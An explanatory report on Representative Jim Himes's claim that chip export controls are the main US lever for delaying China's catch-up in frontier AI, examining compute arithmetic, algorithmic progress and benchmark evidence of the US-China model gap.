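# Jim Himes's claim that chip restrictions are the main US lever against China in AI

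## What Himes said at Brookings

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022, and American politicians have argued ever since over how tight the restrictions should be and how much they achieve. Jim Himes, a Connecticut congressman and the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defended the restrictions on October 21, 2026 at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. He said he had never believed that the United States could keep its lead over China in frontier AI models forever, but that it should keep that lead for as long as possible. He said its lever for doing so is to slow the flow of advanced chips into China.

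China was a side topic at the event. Brookings had announced it in *AI on the ballot* (2026) as a discussion of how data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, had become an issue for voters in the November 3 midterm elections. The speakers discussed local opposition to data centers and then the spread of AI infrastructure around the world.

### The terms in the claim

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The American company Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example, and the Chinese company Huawei makes a line called Ascend. Compute is the amount of calculation available to a developer, which depends on how many chips the developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. Ten thousand chips running for one month supply about as much compute as five thousand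 equally fast chips running for two. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now.

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a government license to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the US rules that cover AI chips. It defines the controlled goods by their technical properties. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad checks the product, the country and the buyer against the rules, and applies for a license if it needs one. BIS then consults other departments, including Defense and State, and grants the license, refuses it or attaches conditions. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that can receive American goods only under a license.

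These rules also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Otherwise they would not cover many of the chips they are meant to restrict, since Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan.

In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to let approved Chinese buyers purchase Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than any they could legally buy before. When Himes recommended slowing the flow of chips to China ten months later, the administration had already partly moved away from that policy.

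### How strong the claim is

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the remark on October 22, and Chinese outlets retold it within hours. The fullest retelling is *美议员承认：没法一直领先中国，那就下重手* (2026), which the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) took from Guancha, a Shanghai news site. Its opening summary describes the chip restrictions as a 关键筹码 (key bargaining chip) in Washington's hands, but the passage it presents as Himes's own words describes them as the 唯一真正的杠杆 (only real lever).

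The second wording is much stronger and probably closer to what he said. A reporter condensing a sentence can easily change *only* to *key*, but a translator has little reason to add both *only* and *real* if Himes used neither. Still, the Chinese is a translation of spoken English, and a single mistranslated adjective could change the meaning of such a short claim.

Whether Himes called chips the only real lever or a key lever affects what evidence would count against him. If they are the only real lever, one other measure that noticeably lengthens the American lead is enough to prove him wrong. Stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones might do that, as might building data centers faster in the United States. If chips are a key lever, the claim can hold even if those measures work, as long as the restrictions also contribute substantially to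 the lead. Another Chinese article from the same day, 中华网's *美议员承认：没法一直领先中国，那就下重手 芯片限制成主要手段*, has a third version, in which chip restrictions are the most effective means. Testing that version would require ranking all the available measures, which is harder than finding a single counterexample.

In other respects Himes claimed less than the headlines suggest. He was talking about frontier models, so Chinese success with factory robots or with cheap models for everyday tasks is irrelevant to his claim. He wanted to slow the flow of chips, which is easier than stopping it, so smuggling counts against him only if it replaces a large part of the lost legal sales. Taken literally, a flow into China also excludes two sources of compute, the chips that Chinese factories make and the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Restrictions could reduce chip imports as intended while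 Chinese developers got their compute from those two sources instead.

Himes expects the lead to end, so by his own account the restrictions only delay that. As reported, he did not say how long the delay would be or what the United States should do with the time. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if something decisive happens in those months, but otherwise it may matter very little.

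### Himes's position

Himes entered the House in 2009 and became the ranking member of its intelligence committee, meaning its senior minority-party member, in 2023. The committee authorizes the intelligence agencies' budgets and receives classified briefings, so he is better placed than most members of Congress to know what the agencies have learned about Chinese AI. He has much less power over chip exports, because BIS decides on licenses and House bills on export controls normally go to the Committee on Foreign Affairs.

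The leaders of that committee have said similar things. Its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks of New York, told a hearing in January 2026 that he was "alarmed" by the administration's policy, which let certain less advanced AI chips go to China. He said the administration was "ceding our advantages in the AI race" (Roll Call, *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties*, 2026). The Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, said at an event hosted by the conservative Hudson Institute that the United States can stay ahead in the race, and even "advance ourselves more ahead", if it keeps American AI chips out of Chinese hands, according to a text posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Mast introduced a bill in December 2025 to give Congress more say over such exports.

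The view that chips matter most has support in both parties, and on this question Mast is closer to Himes than to his own party's president. But Mast suggested that the US lead could grow, whereas Himes assumed that it will eventually disappear. Senior American politicians rarely say this in public, which helps explain why Chinese editors put it in their headlines.

The Democrats' success in the elections of November 3 may give Himes a larger role. The majority party holds the House committee chairs, and a ranking member is the obvious candidate when the majority changes hands. But the Speaker chooses the chair of the intelligence committee, and seniority gives no right to the post. Whoever holds it from January 2027 will set the committee's agenda and decide which officials it calls to testify. That would help the committee find out how many chips reach China and by what routes, but the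 chair would have no power to refuse a license. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the election result to matter mainly because it could bring tougher oversight of AI, a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

### The rest of the discussion

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings's China center, also attended the event. According to 凤凰网, he said that several Chinese companies were preparing to expand abroad on a larger scale over the medium to long term, selling cloud computing and AI services. If China manages to make more chips, he said, they might offer AI models together with the hardware to run them and even the energy supply. He compared this to a Belt and Road for AI, referring to the program under which China has financed and built roads, ports and power plants in other countries. He also said that China treats computing power as part of its national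 infrastructure and has been working to build more data centers.

In April, Chan (2026) had already described China's "full-stack" approach to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, meaning that China is working on every layer of AI at once, from chips and data centers to models and applications. He thinks Chinese policymakers are more interested in putting AI to use than in reaching artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. Cronin and Lai, researchers at the Hudson Institute, draw the same parallel with the Belt and Road in *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*. They write that Xi Jinping, China's leader, now wants to export the country's entire AI ecosystem.

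If Chan is right about China's aims, the two speakers were talking about different contests. Himes measured the race by the quality of the best models. A country can be behind on that measure and still sell its AI to half the world if its models are good enough and cheap enough. Chan's forecast also depends on China making more of its own chips. A slower flow of foreign chips does nothing to prevent that and may encourage it, because Chinese buyers have fewer alternatives.

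Himes also addressed an allegation about the event's main topic, that foreign governments are stirring up American opposition to data centers. He said there were many claims that the Chinese, along with two or three others, were spreading inflammatory material on the subject, but that he did not know whether the claims were true. President Trump, by contrast, had told Fox News in August that China was behind a large part of the opposition. The Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, has pointed to recent disclosures that China, Russia and Iran are doing this, though it says the opposition is also homegrown.

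Foreign accounts may well be adding to the anger online about data centers, but the anger also has obvious domestic causes, including electricity bills. In a September 2025 poll, 44% of Americans supported building data centers and 42% opposed it, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos survey the following year, 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, 77% worried about their electricity rates, and only 14% were willing to live near one. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the shift in opinion is uncertain, but candidates of both parties evidently believed it was real. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling his Republican opponent for the Senate the "face of data centers".

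Two weeks after the Brookings event, the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, compares this with Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's finding that AI ranked last among people's reasons for their votes, at one percent. Chip exports are even more remote from voters' lives than a local data center, so Himes was probably not courting votes with his remark about China.

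### How Chinese media told it

Both Chinese articles have the same headline, which says roughly that an American lawmaker has admitted the United States cannot stay ahead of China forever, so it will come down hard. Himes did make the admission, but the headline writer added the threat, though it is not an absurd reading of a policy of slowing another country's access to technology.

The two accounts differ below the headline. 凤凰网 keeps close to the newspaper report. 中华网 drops the direct quotation and interprets Himes's remarks to mean that he had openly placed chip controls among the tools for suppressing China in the AI race, and that Washington was no longer bothering to present them as a national security measure. It also changes his comment on foreign agitation. Himes said he did not know whether the allegations were true, but 中华网 has him conceding that there is no solid evidence for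 them.

The charge about national security assumes that keeping a lead is separate from protecting security. American officials disagree, because the same AI can serve an army or an intelligence service. The aim of keeping a lead was also public before October 2026. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech in September 2022 that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. Himes repeated that aim and was franker than Sullivan about how long the lead could last.

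凤凰网 gives Beijing's response to such remarks by citing what the Chinese foreign ministry has said on many earlier occasions. The ministry accuses the United States of protectionism and bullying, demands that it stop suppressing Chinese technology companies, and promises firm measures to defend China's right to develop. On AI in general, the ministry opposes technological blockades and drawing ideological lines, and offers to share China's experience with other countries.

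## How the supply of chips limits AI development

Slowing the flow of chips protects the American lead only if developers with fewer chips build worse models, or build them later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress at the frontier depends on compute, better algorithms and data. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer whose stock of chips stays the same can therefore fall behind.

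### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, chips run a vast amount of text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. After every batch they adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the text a little better. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. So the compute for a training run is roughly:

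training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many current models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and in that case only these active parameters count.

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text requires 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a single chip would need 6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,900 years. Ten thousand chips sharing the work would finish in about 69 days, and five thousand in about 139.

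Forty percent is optimistic for a Chinese developer. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for this kind of training at two Chinese companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but weaker memory and links to other chips. At those rates, the run on 10,000 chips takes 80 to 187 days.

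Money is less of an obstacle than the supply of chips. Denain and Wu assume that one chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. The 69-day run uses 16.7 million chip-hours, so it would cost $25 million to $50 million. Many companies could pay that if they could find the chips.

A developer with half the chips can train for twice as long, or finish on time by training a smaller model or using less text. Taking longer gives rivals time to release something better. A smaller model tends to retain less knowledge. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, tested two sizes of its latest model and found that the larger one did significantly better on questions of knowledge, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company had expected this, because a model with more parameters retains more of its training text.

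### Experiments, practice and users

Before the final training run that produces a released model, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong. If the 69-day run used 12.3% of a project's compute, the whole project would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about a year and a half.

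A shortage at this stage is hard to see from outside because it doesn't delay any announced model. Researchers instead test fewer ideas, or test them on models too small to show whether the ideas will work at full size. A company that follows the leaders can skip some of this testing by learning what worked for them. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

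Developers also use chips for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Most of the chip time goes into producing the attempts, which uses the hardware inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that chips run much further below their peak speed in this work than in ordinary training. A developer short of chips has to give the model fewer attempts or shorter tasks, so the model ends up weaker at the skills that depend most on practice.

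Serving users also takes compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. The model in the example could therefore generate 60 trillion tokens with the compute used to train it. Ten million users who each received 100,000 tokens a day would use that much compute every two months. Current models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question, so rationing users' compute can also make the answers worse.

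In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers for its model Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them, as Shen reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). Two days earlier, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) had described the model as a rival to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key performance benchmarks. DeepSeek also said that a lack of high-end hardware limited how much use its online service for the larger version of V4 could handle, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. The company expected the limit to last until Huawei shipped new systems in quantity in the second half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

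Moonshot's trouble hardly matters if, like Himes, one looks at the quality of the best models. But researchers often need the same chips that serve users. Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting delivery demands consumed most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research on the next generation. So a shortage that first forces a company to turn away customers can also weaken its next model.

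### Slower chips

A country that cannot buy fast chips can try to use more slow ones. If its chips are a fifth as fast, the run in the example needs 50,000 of them to finish in 69 days. A fivefold difference is realistic. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best.

The slower chips supply the same compute in theory, but they are harder to use. If each draws 700 watts, as an H100 does, the chips alone need 35 megawatts instead of 7. The developer also has to connect five times as many chips, and each spends more of its time exchanging results with the others because its share of the calculation is smaller. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips has five or six failures a day and a run on 50,000 has about 27. A failure can halt the whole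 run until the operators replace the chip and reload the last saved copy of the model. A manufacturer also has to make the additional 40,000 chips.

Peak speed also leaves out how quickly data reach the processor. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every active parameter from the memory beside the processor. In the example, that is 200 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the reading takes about 60 milliseconds while the arithmetic takes one millisecond, and the processor would be idle more than 98% of the time. The model is too big for a single H100, but spreading it over several would reduce both times by the same factor.

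Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. Even so, a chip with fast memory can serve far more people than its arithmetic speed suggests. Feith made this point about the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, whose memory makes it useful for running AI at large scale.

In training, the links between chips matter as much as the chips' own speed. Groups of chips process different batches of text, then must combine their corrections to the model, at least one number for every active parameter, before continuing. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle waiting for data. The H800 has slower links than the H100, so it can do less useful work even though its peak speed is the same.

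### The case that compute decides

Three witnesses have told Senate committees that compute matters more than anything else in the competition with China. Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, said compute would probably be the decisive factor, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called the difference in computing resources the largest single US advantage. He thought that without the controls, China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

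The third was Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and needs huge numbers of chips itself.

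The argument does not depend on Anthropic's word, because China has plenty of the other inputs. It trains more scientists and engineers than the United States, and by Chhabra's figures it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. A developer with spare engineers and electricity but too few chips gains more from another thousand chips than from another thousand engineers. Chhabra's word *controllable* is also close to what Himes meant by a lever. The best chips come from a handful of factories, so they are easier to restrict than ideas, which can spread through publications or job changes.

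*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from Allen's own institute, CSIS, gives a reason for doubt. According to the paper, China has access to enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000 at the time, and might keep pace as clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. Even if China had far fewer chips in total, it could concentrate them on one frontier model.

Gathering enough chips for a final training run is possible, but that run is a small part of the work. Developers also need chips for experiments, practice runs and serving users. By one estimate, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, according to Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. To match that one company in every use of chips, Chinese developers would have to pool nearly all their compute, even though they compete with one another. CSIS also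 expects gathering enough chips for a final run to become harder, since a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

### Better algorithms

The main objection to the claim that chip supply limits AI development is that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. Researchers keep improving model designs, training methods and data, so a model that needed 10,000 chips last year may need far fewer now. If the requirement falls fast enough, a shortage of chips matters less.

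Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe in several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra compute adds by itself, and counted the rest of the improvement over time as algorithmic progress. The three families gave very different answers, so the result has a wide range.

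Anson Ho later made a broader guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, to include the practice stage of training. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed and so left out much of what developers actually improve. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to reach each level of ability that another model has already reached. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

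The last column below shows how long the compute requirement would take to fall tenfold. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would have to wait that long to match the rival's present model, if it learned every new method immediately.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times (range 1.8 to 6.4) | 2.3 years |
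| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

For a company trying to catch up, the higher figures are probably closer to the truth, because it can use better data as well as better methods. If the computation needed falls sixfold in a year, the model in the example would need 4 × 10²⁴ operations a year later, and a developer with only 1,000 chips could train it in 116 days. Something similar happened with DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1 ten times as many, but calls the o1 figure speculative.

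But the leader can use the better methods too. With ten times the chips, it can train a model that needs ten times the compute while the follower reproduces last year's model. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips only if they help the developer with fewer chips more, and Ho finds little sign that they do. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying helps followers, as when a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But rich companies copy too, and a developer that copies a method perfectly still has to do its own training run. Distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, helps followers most, but Ho doubts that it cuts the compute they need by a full factor of ten. He concludes that developers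 with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the difference, though a large breakthrough might change that.

Some algorithmic improvements may even favor the side with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared small transformers, the design behind today's language models, with small LSTMs, an older design. The transformers needed about an eighth of the LSTMs' compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. If other advances follow the same pattern, a developer limited to small training runs gains less from each new idea. The evidence is weak, because the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and the conclusions about large models rest on a very long extrapolation.

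Scarcity can also encourage efficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* gives the shortage of chips as a likely reason for many recent Chinese innovations. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size, which would greatly reduce the compute needed if the claim holds up. Chinese companies publish much of their work, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) credits this openness with helping them stay close to the frontier despite their lack of compute. But it also lets American companies run the same methods on more chips.

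### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers still complain about a lack of chips, which suggests that better algorithms have not made chips unimportant. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, called the lack of chips and computing resources the most severe problem. Allen quoted both men to the Senate. He also cited Liang's remark that Chinese companies need two to four times the compute for the same results, which he attributed to the H800. But the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so weaker training methods or data may explain part of the gap.

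Alibaba's Lin said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts China's domestic supply of AI chips in 2026 at 3.5 million and demand at more than five million, though these figures count fast and slow chips alike.

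Executives have reasons to exaggerate the chip shortage. It gives them an excuse for a disappointing model, and talking about it may win subsidies from Beijing or looser rules from Washington. The companies' actions are better evidence. Moonshot turned away paying customers, which it probably wouldn't have done just to make a political point.

Moonshot also expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of a much larger model, GLM-5.5. One of those people said that new American limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027, but attributed part of the existing delay to American companies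 becoming better at stopping distillation.

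## How far China is behind

Himes assumes that the United States leads in frontier models. Most tests from 2026 support him, showing the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American models then available to the public. The American lead in computing power is much larger. China may not be behind in everyday use of AI.

### How a score becomes a number of months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because good models soon solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from different benchmarks into one index, using a method from Ho and colleagues. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is by finding the values that best fit all the scores. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

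One way to convert the gap from points to months is to find how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. Another is to divide the gap by the rate at which the top scores rise, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from two months earlier, scored 145.3. The difference of 8.7 points is about seven and a half months of progress. But the margin of error for Qwen3-Max alone runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range of nearly a year's progress, so comparing just two models gives only weak evidence of the size of the gap.

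Averages are more reliable than single comparisons. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek's R1 came unusually close in January 2025, scoring above OpenAI's o1-mini, which was four months older, and below o1, which was one month older. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found an average gap of four months between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

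The average difference over that period was eight points. At 14 points a year, that would be a gap of seven months rather than four. The two methods give different results because the best models improve in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points grows that day, but the time since American models were at the current Chinese level stays the same.

### The US government's tests

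The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does its own testing. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical model treats every task as an exam question with a certain difficulty and every AI model as a student with a certain ability. On CAISI's points scale, this amounts to:

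chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. On this scale, a model solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, and 400 extra points multiply its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model with the closest score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

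DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI committed to a set of tests before it saw any scores, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

CAISI's next major evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. The Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, so it was six months behind. In hacking, it matched a model only four months older. The scores below come from the two evaluations.

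| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing public software) | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39% |

The gap is wider on PortBench and the hacking challenges than in the first three rows, where China seems to have almost caught up. PortBench is secret, so developers cannot train on its tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But the hacking challenges are public, and the gap is just as wide there. Because these challenges are hard and take many steps, the gap suggests that Chinese models have more trouble with long tasks.

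### Long tasks and training for the test

A small difference in reliability becomes a large one when a task has many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. They score almost equally well on single-step questions, but on a 50-step task where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second 22%. Real models can often notice and correct their mistakes, so this arithmetic exaggerates the effect, but two models with similar exam results can still differ greatly at programming or hacking.

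Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, fit this pattern. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

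Developers can also raise a score by training on material that closely resembles the test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at a remarkable number of companies, many of which buy data for benchmarks where they trail. Z.ai has an extra motive because its scores affect its share price. The practice makes any public benchmark weaker evidence than a secret one, but it doesn't necessarily make China look better than it is, since American companies do it too.

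### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was so popular that it exhausted the company's computing power, led many people to conclude in July 2026 that the American lead was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

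The remaining gap depended heavily on the index used. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. More than half the weight of the first index fell on agent tasks and short programming problems, which suited Kimi K3. Epoch AI's index also included research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored below a GPT-5.2 model seven months older. The Epoch AI estimate was preliminary, but it is the better guide to overall capability because it drew on a wider range of abilities.

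British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. On another test with 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

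Even so, China has gained ground in cyber. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The corresponding gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret because two models that both score close to 100% will be only a few points apart, even if one is much better at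 harder work.

### The American releases of November

That trend reversed late in the year, at least on one index. On October 27 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, which relies more on unpublished questions and gives 55% of the weight to four complex agent tasks. The best American model then scored 58 and the best Chinese one 46. By December 8, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the top scores were 65 and 47. The American lead had grown from 12 points to 18, and American companies held all of the top ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article republished by a Chinese business news site.

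Huxiu contrasts this with a four-point gap in January, but that was measured on an older version with easier tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable. The increase from 12 to 18 points is a fair comparison, but the gap is still hard to express in months. American models had just gained seven points in six weeks, and at that rate 18 points would take three to four months. If progress is normally slower, the gap is longer. A few Chinese releases could also narrow it again, as Kimi K3 did in July.

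### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons depend on when companies let others test their models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company gave it to selected organizations on April 7 and released Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, to the public in June. In a comparison of public models, Anthropic therefore appears to reach this ability three and a half months after its staff had it.

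Scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, and estimated that more thorough safety testing alone might delay American releases by another month. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but they probably release them sooner because they need publicity and customers. The true gap between the laboratories is therefore probably longer than the gap between their released models.

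Government hacking tests overstate how far China is behind in what customers can do with the models. CAISI wanted to measure the full ability of American models, so it switched off the external filters that stop them from helping with attacks. Ordinary customers get those models with the filters on, whereas anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can run it without such filters.

The time since the US reached China's current level can also differ from the time China will need to reach the current US level. Himes's hope of keeping the lead as long as possible concerns the second. Scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and estimated that they would match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April release, with a range of about 6.5 to 12.5 months. That is longer than the four or five months by which Kimi K3 trailed, but it assumes that both companies keep improving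 at their recent pace.

### The gap in computing power

Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. They usually multiply the number of each type of chip sold by its speed relative to an H100. The result is especially uncertain for China, because official sales don't include smuggled chips and Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. An estimate of the chips inside China can therefore differ greatly from an estimate of the chips Chinese companies control.

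Huxiu cites a December estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300s by the end of 2026. That is five times what ByteDance's AI research division will have and more than 36 times what DeepSeek will have. A B300 does roughly 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H100 at the precision common in training, so OpenAI and Anthropic would each have the equivalent of about four million H100s, ByteDance's division about 800,000 and DeepSeek fewer than 120,000.

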